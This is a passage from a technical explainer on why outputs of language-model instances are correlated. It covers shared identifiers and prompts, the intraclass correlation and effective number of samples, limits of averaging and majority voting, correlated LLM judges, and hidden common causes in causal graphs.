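| Model | Identifiers | Squared bias | Independent variance | Covariance part | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | Private | 0.001 | 0.057 | −0.016 | 0.041 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Shared | 0.001 | 0.057 | 0.153 | 0.211 |
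| GPT-6 Sol | Same millisecond | 0.375 | 0.013 | −0.002 | 0.385 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Shared | 0.000 | 0.054 | 0.138 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Same millisecond | 0.351 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.368 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Shared | 0.001 | 0.057 | 0.034 | 0.092 |

With shared identifiers, the correlation between two members (covariance divided by variance) is about 0.90 for Sol, 0.85 for Gemini and 0.20 for Luna. With same-millisecond identifiers, bias makes up 97% of Sol's loss. With private identifiers, the estimated covariance is slightly negative for all three models, but this may just reflect which identifiers happened to come up, since all three models were given the same ones.

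The correlation and the bias need different remedies. Giving each instance its own random identifier would remove the correlation, but time-stamped identifiers leave the bias in place.

A shared influence counts as bias if it is the same for every group, and as correlation if it varies between groups. The same-millisecond identifiers all came from one moment in September 2026, so the date was constant and could only shift the average. In a further experiment with single instances, Ezaki and colleagues varied the creation date between 2016, 2026 and 2036 and used much lower targets, from 1/220 to 1/120. Sol participated in 95% of cases in which the date put the identifier below the target and in 0.5% of the others. At a target of 1/145, identifiers from 2016 fall below it and those from 2036 fall above it. If a coin toss picked one of those two dates for a whole group, Sol's rates imply a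 correlation of about 0.89 between members, even though no two of them would have the same identifier.

The formula also shows why identical instances might do best by all staying out. If their choices always match, the loss simplifies to q² + μ(1 − 2q). For a target of 1/3, this is 1/9 + μ/3, so any participation increases the loss. Without an identifier, Gemini never participated, and its loss was 0.111. Summaries of its reasoning often included the argument that identical agents with identical prompts make identical choices.

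The loss is lowest when exactly one of the four members participates, at 1/144, or about 0.007. The correlation between their choices is then −1/3, the lowest possible for four exchangeable choices. To coordinate this way, the members would need some way to take different roles, and the prompt assigned none.

### Predictions that held and predictions that failed

Ezaki and colleagues fixed most of their predictions before collecting the data. They used participation rates measured in single instances to predict how groups with new identifiers and subject lines would behave. Under shared identifiers, they predicted losses of 0.197 for Sol and 0.185 for Gemini, and observed losses of 0.211 and 0.192. Predictions for same-millisecond identifiers were similarly close. This agreement is better evidence for the mechanism than the high unanimity alone, because the predictions came from instances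 that were never in a group.

The forecasts for Luna were less accurate. Ezaki and colleagues expected 48% of its groups to be unanimous under a shared identifier, but 33% were.

The threshold rule failed most clearly when the members were numbered 1 to 4. Read as 128-bit numbers, these identifiers are practically zero, so the rule predicts that everyone will participate. The predicted loss for Sol was 0.369, but the observed loss was 0.075. Members 1, 2, 3 and 4 participated in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups, so Sol evidently handled small counting numbers in some other way. The choices also weren't exchangeable, since each number had its own participation rate. The number of participants therefore varied less from group to group than it would have with four interchangeable choices at the same average rate, which kept the loss down despite an average participation of 57%.

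The threshold rule also weakened at a target of 1/2, where the effect fell below the predicted minimum of 0.4 in all four threshold settings. In total, 21 of the paper's 89 predictions failed. Knowing which field the instances share is not enough to predict a correlation, because the rule can change with the target or the format.

The name of the field also matters. When Ezaki and colleagues renamed "agent_id" to "record_id", sharing it still made 59% of Sol's groups unanimous, compared with an expected 19%. The increase in loss was about half as large as with "agent_id", and Gemini mostly stopped participating. When the prompt contained both a private agent_id and a shared record_id, both models relied on the private agent_id, and the loss stayed near its level for private identifiers.

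The choices were still correlated in another version, where the prompt said that each agent must participate with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the others. With a shared identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were unanimous, where independent choices would have given 18% and 40%. Sharing the identifier raised the loss by 0.12 for Sol and 0.06 for Gemini, compared with 0.17 for both without the instruction. When the prompt contained the instruction but no identifier, Sol participated only 3% of the time and Gemini never did. So the instruction didn't get either model to use the sampler as its source of randomness.

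Giving each prompt its own random number between 0 and 1 worked much better. In all 768 answers, Sol, Gemini and Luna participated exactly when the number was below 1/3. Putting the same number in all four prompts would presumably have made every group unanimous.

Incidental text can have a similar effect without any identifier. In an earlier experiment with Japanese prompts, Sol's groups had a higher loss when all four members saw the same subject line than when each saw a different one, and reasoning widened this gap by 0.029. Ezaki and colleagues later searched the data and found that Sol participated more often if the length of the subject line, or the code number of its first character, was divisible by 3. The code-number feature coincided with five colour words, so the words may have caused the effect. Either feature raised participation by 43 percentage points with new Japanese subject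 lines, but neither had a noticeable effect with English ones.

Sol and the Gemini models also gave the same answer to the same identifier in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with 53% expected if their answers were independent. A group of different models might therefore stay correlated if it shares an identifier, though Ezaki and colleagues didn't test mixed groups. Each of their studies was a single run on closed models, with no tools or conversation history, and nearly all used one wording of the task. The experiments show that a shared incidental field can make some current models' answers almost fully correlated, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

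### Instances that continue the same reasoning

When several runs continue from the same reasoning text, that text becomes part of their prompt. A user might copy a long conversation into several windows, or a program might generate one analysis and then ask for a verdict several times. The runs then share any random choices made in that reasoning.

Smolin and Wilder found that about half of the variance in reported probabilities for a given case came from differences between stretches of reasoning. They tested three kinds of cases: the Werewolf games, patients who might have chronic kidney disease, and survey experiments in which one of two conditions might produce the higher average. For each of 30 cases of each kind, they sampled five stretches of reasoning and then asked for a probability five times after each stretch. They deliberately didn't ask for a number in the reasoning itself,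 so the runs that continued it still had to choose one.

If five reports on the same case each start afresh, their average has one fifth of the variance of a single report. If all five continue the same reasoning and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance formula gives (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 0.6 of a single report's variance. Adding more reports that continue that reasoning cannot reduce the figure below 0.5, because they all share its errors.

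Smolin and Wilder also checked whether the dependence extends across different questions. They sampled 20 stretches of reasoning per case and followed each with 16 questions. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. They then predicted each type of answer from the other, first using runs that continued the same reasoning as the runs they were predicting, and then using runs with different reasoning about the same case.

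Evidence from different reasoning still predicted the answers better than chance, as expected when the weights and the case are the same. Evidence from the same reasoning was generally better, sometimes by a lot. The reasoning therefore shifts something that several later answers share, and an instance's answer to one question better predicts other answers that continue its reasoning than those of a fresh instance. Smolin and Wilder ran these tests only on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, so the figure of one half may not hold for stronger models.

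### Do similar stories and slogans show dependence?

When several instances receive the same open-ended request, they often write much the same thing. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 requests based on real users' queries, such as writing a motto for a social media page. They sampled 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models at temperature 1. They then used a separate program to turn each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

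Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random from the whole collection. They also found word-for-word overlaps between answers to different phrasings of the same request, so the repetition extends to prompts that are similar but not identical.

None of this requires the answers to be dependent once the model and the request are fixed. Let A and B be the vectors of two answers, scaled to length 1, so that their cosine similarity is the product A·B. If the answers are independent draws from the same distribution, then

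E[A·B] = E[A]·E[B] = |E[A]|²

The right-hand side describes only how a single answer is distributed. Suppose a model has two ideas whose vectors are at right angles, and it uses the first 90% of the time. Two independent answers then have an average similarity of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. That is as high as the measured values, yet reading one answer doesn't help predict the next. High similarity for a fixed request therefore shows a narrow output distribution.

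If the request varies and the observer doesn't know which one the instances received, their answers are dependent. The similarity between answers to a shared request minus the similarity between answers to unrelated requests is then analogous to a covariance, and it is about 0.7 here. But much of this difference arises because two answers to the same request are about the same subject, which would also be true of people's answers.

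In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the similarity comes from answering the same request. They reproduced the original result with 15 newer models and twelve requests for metaphors, finding an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. They then used the original study's data to compare answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some of the similarity still comes from repeated ideas.

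Sorting the answers by content shows the narrowness more directly. Of the 750 answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected when asking for a metaphor for time, 80.5% compared it to a river. The next most common comparison, to a sculptor, appeared in 18.4% (some answers offered several metaphors). Lists of metaphors came mainly from five of the 15 models. Someone who doesn't know which model is running can therefore take one list as a sign that another is more likely, while someone who already knows the model learns nothing of this kind from it.

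Rewording the request can make the answers less concentrated on one idea. When the prompt asked for unusual imagery or told the model to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase, though, and Schaeffer and colleagues didn't establish whether the answers were as good.

A narrow distribution isn't necessarily a defect, since people also compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues had no reliable human answers for comparison, but the design of *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes them. It has 390 requests in 13 languages, with about three human answers and 50 answers from each of 23 models per request. Each request counts as one observation, because pairs formed from the same 50 answers aren't independent even when the answers are. This comparison can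 show whether models repeat themselves more than people do. Finding dependence between instances would instead require holding the model and request fixed and checking whether answers produced together, for example in the same batch, resemble each other more than answers produced separately.

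## How strongly do errors correlate across questions, and what is another sample worth?

A user who wants a more reliable answer can ask a model the same question several times, then average the answers or take a vote. If the runs use separate random numbers, their answers to any one question are independent. Even so, thirty answers may be hardly better than one, because a model that gets a question wrong tends to make the same mistake each time.

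Averaging removes only the errors that differ from run to run. We have to look at many questions to see how much this helps, and across questions the errors of independent runs are correlated.

### Why independent answers have correlated errors

Pick a question J at random from some set, and let e_1 and e_2 be the errors of two instances that answer it. The law of total covariance states that

Cov(e_1, e_2) = E[Cov(e_1, e_2 | J)] + Cov(E[e_1 | J], E[e_2 | J])

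In words, the covariance is the average covariance within a question plus the covariance, over questions, of the two mean errors. To derive it, start from the definition of covariance, which on a single question gives

E[e_1 e_2 | J] = Cov(e_1, e_2 | J) + E[e_1 | J] E[e_2 | J]

Averaging over the questions turns the left side into E[e_1 e_2], and subtracting E[e_1] E[e_2] from both sides gives the law.

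For two instances with the same weights, the same prompt and separate random numbers, the covariance within a question is zero. They also have the same mean error on each question, which we can call m_J. What remains is

Cov(e_1, e_2) = Var(m_J)

This is the same formula as for a shared prompt, because the question is part of the prompt. The covariance is zero only if the model's mean error is the same on every question.

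Let A stand for Var(m_J) and B for the average variance of the answers to a single question. Over the whole set, one error then has variance A + B, and the correlation between two errors is the share of this variance that lies between questions:

ρ = A / (A + B)

This share is the intraclass correlation. Suppose a model's average answer is 2 units too high on half of the questions and 2 units too low on the rest, and its answers to each question scatter around their average with variance 1. Then A is 4, B is 1 and ρ is 0.8, even though no answer influences any other.

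Averaging N answers to a question reduces the scatter but leaves m_J untouched, so the variance of the average is A + B/N. If the N errors were unrelated even across questions, it would be (A + B)/N. The effective number of answers, N_eff, is the number of such unrelated answers that would give the variance we actually have. Setting (A + B)/N_eff equal to A + B/N gives

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

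which approaches 1/ρ as N grows. Survey statisticians use the same formula for people interviewed in clusters, such as several members of one household.

| ρ | 5 answers are worth | 30 answers are worth | Any number is worth at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.906 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Whatever ρ is, a second answer cuts the scatter from B to B/2, which is half the total reduction possible through repetition. Ten answers achieve 90% of the total.

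When a model answers each of a benchmark's K questions N times, the variance of its overall average error is (A + B/N)/K. If the budget allows M answers in total, then K = M/N and the variance is (NA + B)/M, which is smallest when N is 1. An answer to a new question is therefore a better use of the budget than another answer to an old one, as long as it costs no more.

### Thirty answers to a Fermi problem

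*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports the largest direct measurement of these quantities. The study used Fermi problems, which ask for a quantity that nobody can look up, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. Fifteen open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion weights gave 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions, in teams of 2 to 30 instances that didn't communicate. Most models answered each question about 350 times, at a temperature of 0.4.

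They measured errors in orders of magnitude, as the base-10 logarithm of the estimate minus that of the true value. An answer 100 times too large has an error of 2, and one 100 times too small has an error of −2. A team's answer is the average of the logarithms of its members' estimates, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the instances in a team were almost exactly independent on each question. After they subtracted the mean error for the question and the run, correlations between teammates ranged from −0.010 to 0.032, depending on the model. When they subtracted only the mean for the question, the correlation reached 0.65 for one model, Qwen3-8B. Some models had received different versions of the prompt in different runs. Teammates always shared a version, so they also shared its effect on their answers, and subtracting only the mean for the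 question did not remove that effect.

Across the set of questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a median correlation (ρ) of 0.906, so thirty answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. The correlation ranged from 0.79 for SmolLM3-3B to 0.99 for a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights.

With ρ at 0.906, thirty answers should reduce the variance of the error by about 9%, but the average size of the error fell by less. With errors capped at five orders of magnitude, teams of thirty had a median error 1.7% smaller than single instances did, and the largest reduction for any model was 5.4%. If each model's answers had been unbiased on every question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

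The teammates' answers were independent draws from a distribution centred on the wrong value. To check whether teammates had influenced one another or shared some hidden randomness, Fortuna and Bertalanič simulated teams by drawing each member's answer separately from the model's stored answers to the same question. The real teams' errors differed from those of the simulated teams by a median of only 0.005 orders of magnitude.

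Part of the shared error has a simple pattern. All fifteen models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover typically near a million. But a linear fit to this trend explained a median of only 17% of the variance between questions, and the rest was specific to the question. Errors in the answer key contributed little. Removing the 29 questions that an audit flagged as suspicious reduced the typical shared error by about 5%.

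The intraclass correlation, ρ, can vary a lot with the questions a model is asked. On 500 questions from Science Olympiad contests, the median ρ was 0.887, and averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.0%. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, the median ρ was 0.763. One model, gpt-oss-20b, had a ρ of 0.84 on the Science Olympiad questions but only 0.19 on the container questions, where thirty of its answers were worth about 4.5 independent answers and averaging them reduced its error by 21.7%. The container figures are rough because they come from only 15 questions, but they fit the formula's prediction that averaging helps most when answers scatter widely around a nearly correct mean.

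### Attempts to reduce the shared error

In the Fermi study, discussion reduced disagreement among instances but hardly changed the variance between questions, A. Instances in teams of five saw their teammates' answers and revised their own in two further rounds. The typical interquartile range within teams fell by 93%. By the last round, 12 of the 15 models had at least three of five instances giving the same number on half or more of the questions. The median change in A was −0.9%.

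One instance had an average error of 2.281 orders of magnitude, five averaged instances had 2.251, and five that had debated had 2.233. The total improvement of 2.1% cost fifteen times as much text as a single answer. Instances that revised their own answer without seeing anyone else's improved just as much, so the revision probably caused the gain and the exchange of answers caused the agreement. This happened even when the prompt stated that the goal was not consensus. An observer who sees only the final round would find near-unanimous teams and could easily mistake their agreement for accuracy. (A software fault showed some instances a garbled version of a teammate's answer, but the results were nearly the same without the affected teams.)

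Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled disagreement in the four models tested, but changed the error of a team of ten instances by about 1% at most. A higher temperature adds scatter, but averaging removes most of it, and the mean error stays roughly the same.

For the same reason, a lower ρ does not always mean better answers. In one experiment with a mixed team of five models, Fortuna and Bertalanič asked each instance to list the factors in its estimate and left the multiplication to a calculator. The intraclass correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.19. By the formula, this should make each extra answer far more valuable, but the correlation fell because the answers became much more erratic, and the team's error rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore count a change as reducing the shared error only if A falls and the team's answers improve.

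Two changes came close to that standard. Giving each instance a different method of estimation reduced the team's error by 4.6%, but the result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of methods tried. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B, skipping one of the network's 28 layers reduced the error by about 11%. Every instance skips the same layer, so any benefit comes from a better mean answer and not from more varied answers.

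Estimates can also be corrected using questions whose true values are known. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a straight line from estimates to true values on nine tenths of the questions and applied it to the rest. This raised the median improvement for teams of thirty from 1.5% to 4.3%. The line removed the model's overall tendency to guess too high but left A almost unchanged, because it applies the same correction to every question with the same estimate.

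These results come from fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off, and only four had more than 15 billion weights. Frontier models and reasoning models might behave differently. The prompts also asked for the final number before the explanation, so differences in reasoning had little chance to produce different numbers. The results therefore can't show whether a model that tries several approaches before it commits to an answer would have a much lower ρ or would arrive at the same wrong assumption each time.

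### The same contrast in yes-or-no answers

For the eight classifiers that Khalaf and colleagues tested, answers were also almost uncorrelated within a prompt on average, but often strongly correlated across all the prompts.

To check all eight classifiers at once, Khalaf and colleagues calculated the entropy of each one's answers on a prompt, which measures in bits how unpredictable the answers are. They added up the eight entropies and subtracted the entropy of the combined pattern of answers. The difference is zero only if the eight are jointly independent. With so few calls, it would be above zero even for independent answers, so they compared it with the difference after shuffling each classifier's calls, which keeps each classifier's share of yeses but destroys any link between classifiers.

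Eight yes-or-no answers can form 256 patterns, more than the 100 calls made on each prompt, so this test could have missed a weak dependence. The Fermi study gives tighter limits, and it compares instances of one model. For classifiers, the correlation across prompts also includes correct answers. Two classifiers that were always right would have perfectly correlated answers on a mixture of safe and unsafe prompts, even though neither made any errors.

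### When a majority vote makes things worse

Averaging suits numerical answers, but yes-or-no answers are usually combined by majority vote. Suppose a model is right with probability 0.8 on half of the questions and 0.4 on the other half. A single answer is right 60% of the time. A majority vote over many answers is almost always right on the easier questions and almost always wrong on the harder ones, because there the wrong answer is more common.

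| Number of votes | Right on easier questions | Right on harder questions | Right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% | 63% |
| 25 | nearly 100% | 15% | 58% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 2% | 51% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

A few extra votes improve overall accuracy, because accuracy on the easier questions rises faster than it falls on the harder ones. After that, more votes lower overall accuracy, and a vote over very many answers is less accurate than a single answer.

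*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the usual statement of Condorcet's jury theorem: if voters are independent and each is better than chance, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching certainty. With 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The model in the table is also right 60% of the time, and its repeated answers to any one question are independent, but a majority of 101 of its votes is right only 51% of the time.

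The theorem still holds if we apply it to one question at a time. Its conditions are met on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the voters are worse than chance, so adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. For yes-or-no questions, the accuracy of a very large vote is therefore the share of questions on which a single answer is more likely right than wrong. (A question with a probability of exactly one half counts as half.) If single answers are 60% accurate on average, that share could be anything from just over 20% to 100%.

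In this case, the effective number of answers does not show that a majority vote can do badly. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the variance between questions is 0.2² = 0.04 and the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so ρ is only about 0.17. Even an unlimited number of answers to a question is then equivalent to six independent ones. More answers give a better estimate of how often the model gives each answer to a question, but a majority vote can still choose a wrong answer when the model is usually wrong.

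In this artificial case, someone who knew the two probabilities could use a large vote perfectly by following the majority when it splits about 80 to 20 and the minority when it splits about 60 to 40. She could learn those probabilities only from questions whose correct answers she already had. The "circuits" of Khalaf and colleagues apply this idea. They learn from labelled examples how reliable each classifier is on different kinds of prompt, then choose which to query next and when to stop.

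On real data, Khalaf and colleagues sorted prompts by the share of recorded answers that were right. When more than half but not all were right, their method beat a guess made from the text alone by 5 to 44 percentage points, depending on the task. When half or fewer were right, further queries to the same classifiers tended to reinforce the error.

They also derived how quickly extra answers pay off when the classifier is never worse than chance. If its probability of being right on a prompt is a, each further answer supplies on average

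d = (2a − 1) ln(a / (1 − a))

units of evidence, and the lowest possible error falls roughly as e raised to minus d times the expected number of answers. For a = 0.8, d is about 0.83. For a = 0.55 it is about 0.02, so reaching the same reliability takes some 40 times as many answers. If a model's accuracies are spread evenly just above one half, their results imply that the average error over all prompts falls only in inverse proportion to the average cost. Halving the error then means doubling the spending, because the nearly random prompts use up most of the budget.

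### A committee model with one shared factor

Real questions don't fall into two neat groups. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, describe a smoother version, in which each voter has a hidden score

Z_i = √r W + √(1 − r) ε_i

W is a shared factor that varies from case to case, such as how misleading a question is, and ε_i is the voter's own noise. Both follow the standard normal distribution. The correlation between two voters' hidden scores is r. A voter is right if its score is below a cutoff, chosen so that the voter is right with probability p overall.

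Once W is known the votes are independent, as they are when we know the question. Write Φ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and z for the cutoff Φ⁻¹(p). A very large majority is wrong exactly when a single voter has less than an even chance of being right, which happens when √r W is greater than z. The probability of this is

Φ(−z / √r)

For p = 0.8, the cutoff z is about 0.84, and a single voter is wrong 20% of the time. A committee of unlimited size is still wrong 14% of the time if r is 0.6, and 18% of the time if r is 0.84. At r = 0 its error falls to zero, consistent with Condorcet's theorem. Li and Hai also prove that when r is above zero for both good and bad cases, no rule that uses only the votes can reduce the error to zero.

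In this model, unlike the example with two groups, a majority vote among many voters always beats a single voter who is right more than half the time. This follows from the assumed bell curve, which puts fewer than half of the cases on the wrong side. The formula describes diminishing returns reasonably well, but it can't show that voting is safe on questions with a different spread of difficulty.

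To estimate r, Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Each model judged every case once at temperature zero and three times at temperature 0.7. For repeated samples from one model, the estimated correlation between hidden scores had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three samples reduced the average loss by only 0.001. Correlations between hidden scores are generally larger than those between votes, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the ρ of the Fermi study. The estimates are also rough for models that approve or reject nearly everything, and Li and Hai left out the cases they couldn't estimate.

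Correlated errors do more damage to a rule that requires every instance to approve. Suppose each of five instances wrongly approves a faulty program 25% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, all five would approve about one faulty program in 1,000. With r at 0.84, all five would approve about 12% of faulty programs. A developer who treated the five approvals as independent checks would be far too confident in the program.

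Correlation can also change how many approvals a committee should require. In Li and Hai's tests on held-out cases, accounting for correlation changed the best threshold about 41% of the time. But it contributed less than a fifth of the improvement over a simple majority, and most of the improvement came from accounting for how serious each kind of mistake was.

### When repeated sampling does help

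Repeated sampling has worked well on some tasks. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite earlier work in which voting over several lines of reasoning made language models more accurate, and the Fermi results don't contradict this. Sampling helps when the errors vary between runs and the right answer is the most common one.

On many mathematical problems, the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong answer, because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct number with probability 0.4 and each of six wrong numbers with probability 0.1. One answer is wrong more often than not, but the most common of many answers will almost certainly be right. If there were only two options, a large vote would almost certainly fail at the same probability of 0.4. Voting also fails if the model makes one particular mistake, such as misreading the same word, with probability 0.5, however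 many other answers are possible.

Extra samples are worth much more when there is a reliable way to check them. If a program can test each solution, one correct attempt is enough, and the chance that N attempts include one is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single attempt at that question is correct. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, five attempts include a correct one about 96% of the time, whereas a vote among five is right 63% of the time, because the check supplies information that the votes lack. If the checker is another instance of the same model, it may accept the mistakes that the model tends to make.

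Averaging more of a model's numerical estimates helps much only if their mean is close to the truth compared with their scatter. People show the same limits, according to research that Fortuna and Bertalanič cite. Averaging one person's repeated guesses helps less than averaging different people's guesses, but it helps more if the person is asked to start from a different premise. Similarly, a prompt that changes what a language model considers can shift its mean answer, whereas a new seed with the same prompt only draws again from the same distribution.

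Repeated answers also show how variable a model is. If ten runs give ten different estimates, none of them deserves much trust on its own. But ten matching answers may all be a thousand times too high, because the scatter contains no information about m_J.

### How different models compare

In the Fermi study, the correlation between the errors of two different models was 0.591, compared with 0.906 for two answers from one model. One might expect this difference, since different models have different weights. Thirty answers with a correlation of 0.591 are worth 1.65 independent answers, compared with 1.10 at a correlation of 0.906.

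Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% relative to teams that used only one of them. However, Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures, and none was significantly better than a team that used only the most accurate model. When models differ widely in accuracy, a weaker model's lower accuracy can outweigh the benefit of its making different mistakes.

Kohli found a similar limit in a panel of nine judges from seven model families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs,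 whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

According to Kohli, shared difficulty explains only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. But Kohli measures difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, sorted into three levels, which leaves out most of what makes a particular pair misleading. The judges also ran at temperature zero, so apart from hardware noise, their votes on any one question were fixed and could not be statistically dependent. The result therefore concerns errors that coincide across a set of questions, as in the Fermi study.

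Accurate judges can still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared judges that choose the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, five open-weight models each used with two prompt styles. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.21, so the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.41 independent judges.

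Treating correlated votes as separate observations can make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. In one set of simulated comparisons, Hossain and colleagues analysed ten judges' votes on 100 pairs of responses. A test that counted all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once. Repeated samples from one model raise the same problem. If ρ is 0.906, 30 samples on each of 100 questions carry about as much information on the model's average error as single answers to 110 different questions.

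Hossain and colleagues also warn against using the effective number to predict a vote's accuracy. A panel of eleven frontier and open-weight judges had an effective number of 3.83, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three frontier judges had an effective number of only 1.41, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time because each made fewer mistakes.

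## What do the graphical criteria say when a common cause is hidden?

People can hold a variable fixed only if they know its value, and someone who uses a model through a company's service knows few of the relevant values. The company may switch model versions without notice, or put a system prompt (standing instructions that users don't see) before every message. It usually chooses the random seeds too. An observer who left these variables out of the causal graph would infer independences from it that don't hold.

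### Removing hidden variables from a graph

Latent projection takes hidden variables out of a causal graph but keeps track of what they connected. Verma and Pearl introduced it around 1990. Richardson, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs*, give two rules for drawing the new graph:

- Draw A → B if the old graph has a path of arrows leading from A to B on which every variable in between is hidden.
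- Draw A ↔ B if some path joins A and B, every variable in between is hidden, none of them is a collider, and the path has arrowheads pointing into both A and B.

If the weights W are hidden, Y_1 ← W → Y_2 becomes Y_1 ↔ Y_2. If the first prompt X_1 is hidden, task → X_1 → Y_1 becomes task → Y_1. Random numbers that only one instance uses don't connect any other variables, so we can remove them without adding an edge. According to *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (2014), the order in which we remove the variables doesn't change the resulting graph.

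We use m-separation to read independences off the new graph. It has the same rules as d-separation for when a path is open, but paths can now include two-headed arrows. A collider is any variable on a path with arrowheads pointing into it from both sides, such as B in A → B ↔ C.

Richardson and colleagues state that a set of recorded variables m-separates two others in the projection exactly when it d-separates them in the full graph. The projection therefore keeps every independence that the full graph implies among recorded variables. The observer also doesn't have to guess how many hidden variables there are. *Full Law Identification In Graphical Models Of Missing Data* (2020) notes that infinitely many graphs with hidden variables may imply the same independences, and that one mixed graph can represent them all.

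If a two-headed arrow joins two outputs, no set of recorded variables separates them, because the arrow has nothing in the middle to fix.

### Three gaps in a log

Suppose neither instance reads the other's output, and the observer's log lacks just one of the things the instances share.

In the first case, a service sends both calls to the same version of a model and doesn't record which. The log contains both complete prompts, but the projection has Y_1 ↔ Y_2, so fixing the prompts isn't enough. (If the service instead picked a version separately for each call, the calls would have no hidden cause in common, and fixing either prompt would separate the outputs.)

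In the second case, the log contains the version and the users' messages but not the system prompt. The projection again has Y_1 ↔ Y_2, but recording the complete prompt of just one instance, say X_1, would make the outputs separable. The hidden system prompt then connects X_1 with Y_2, and the path becomes Y_1 ← X_1 ↔ Y_2. X_1 isn't a collider on this path, so conditioning on X_1 and the version separates the outputs.

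In the third case, the log contains the version and both complete prompts, but the instances share an unrecorded seed. The projection has the same two-headed arrow. As with the system prompt, a record from one instance would be enough, here a record of its random numbers.

| Missing from the log | Recorded sets that separate the outputs | What would have to be added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version, the same for both calls | None | The version |
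| System prompt, the same for both calls | None | The system prompt or either complete prompt |
| Seed, the same for both calls | None | The seed or either instance's random numbers |

"None" means that the arrows don't guarantee independence.

When some variables are hidden, conditioning on everything in the log can also make independent outputs dependent. Suppose two customers each write their own system prompt, which is long or short with equal probability. The model outputs yes with probability 0.9 under a long prompt and 0.1 under a short one. The customers choose separately, so the outputs are independent. An analyst can't see the prompts but knows their total length from a bill. The projection is then Y_1 ↔ total ↔ Y_2, and the total is a collider. When the total shows that one prompt was long and the other short, each instance outputs yes half the time, but both output yes with probability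 only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The correlation among such pairs is −0.64.

### An imperfect record

Logs often contain a proxy for the missing variable. Suppose a service sends both calls to the same model version, which is equally likely to be lenient or strict. The lenient version outputs yes with probability 0.9 and the strict one with probability 0.1. The outputs have a correlation of 0.64, as with the two prompts at the start. Now suppose the log labels the version correctly only 90% of the time.

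If the label is "lenient", each instance answers yes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Both answer yes with probability 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.73. The covariance is 0.73 − 0.82² = 0.0576 and the variance of each answer is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476, so the correlation is 0.39. By symmetry, it is also 0.39 if the label is "strict".

| Accuracy of the label | Correlation given the label |
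| --- | --- |
| 50% (no information) | 0.64 |
| 70% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.39 |
| 95% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0 |

A version label that is right 70% of the time barely reduces the correlation, and one that is right 95% of the time still leaves more than a third of it. A label that is right 90% of the time reduces the correlation exactly as much as one answer from a third instance of the same version, because a yes from that instance also identifies the version correctly 90% of the time.

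### Summaries of a prompt

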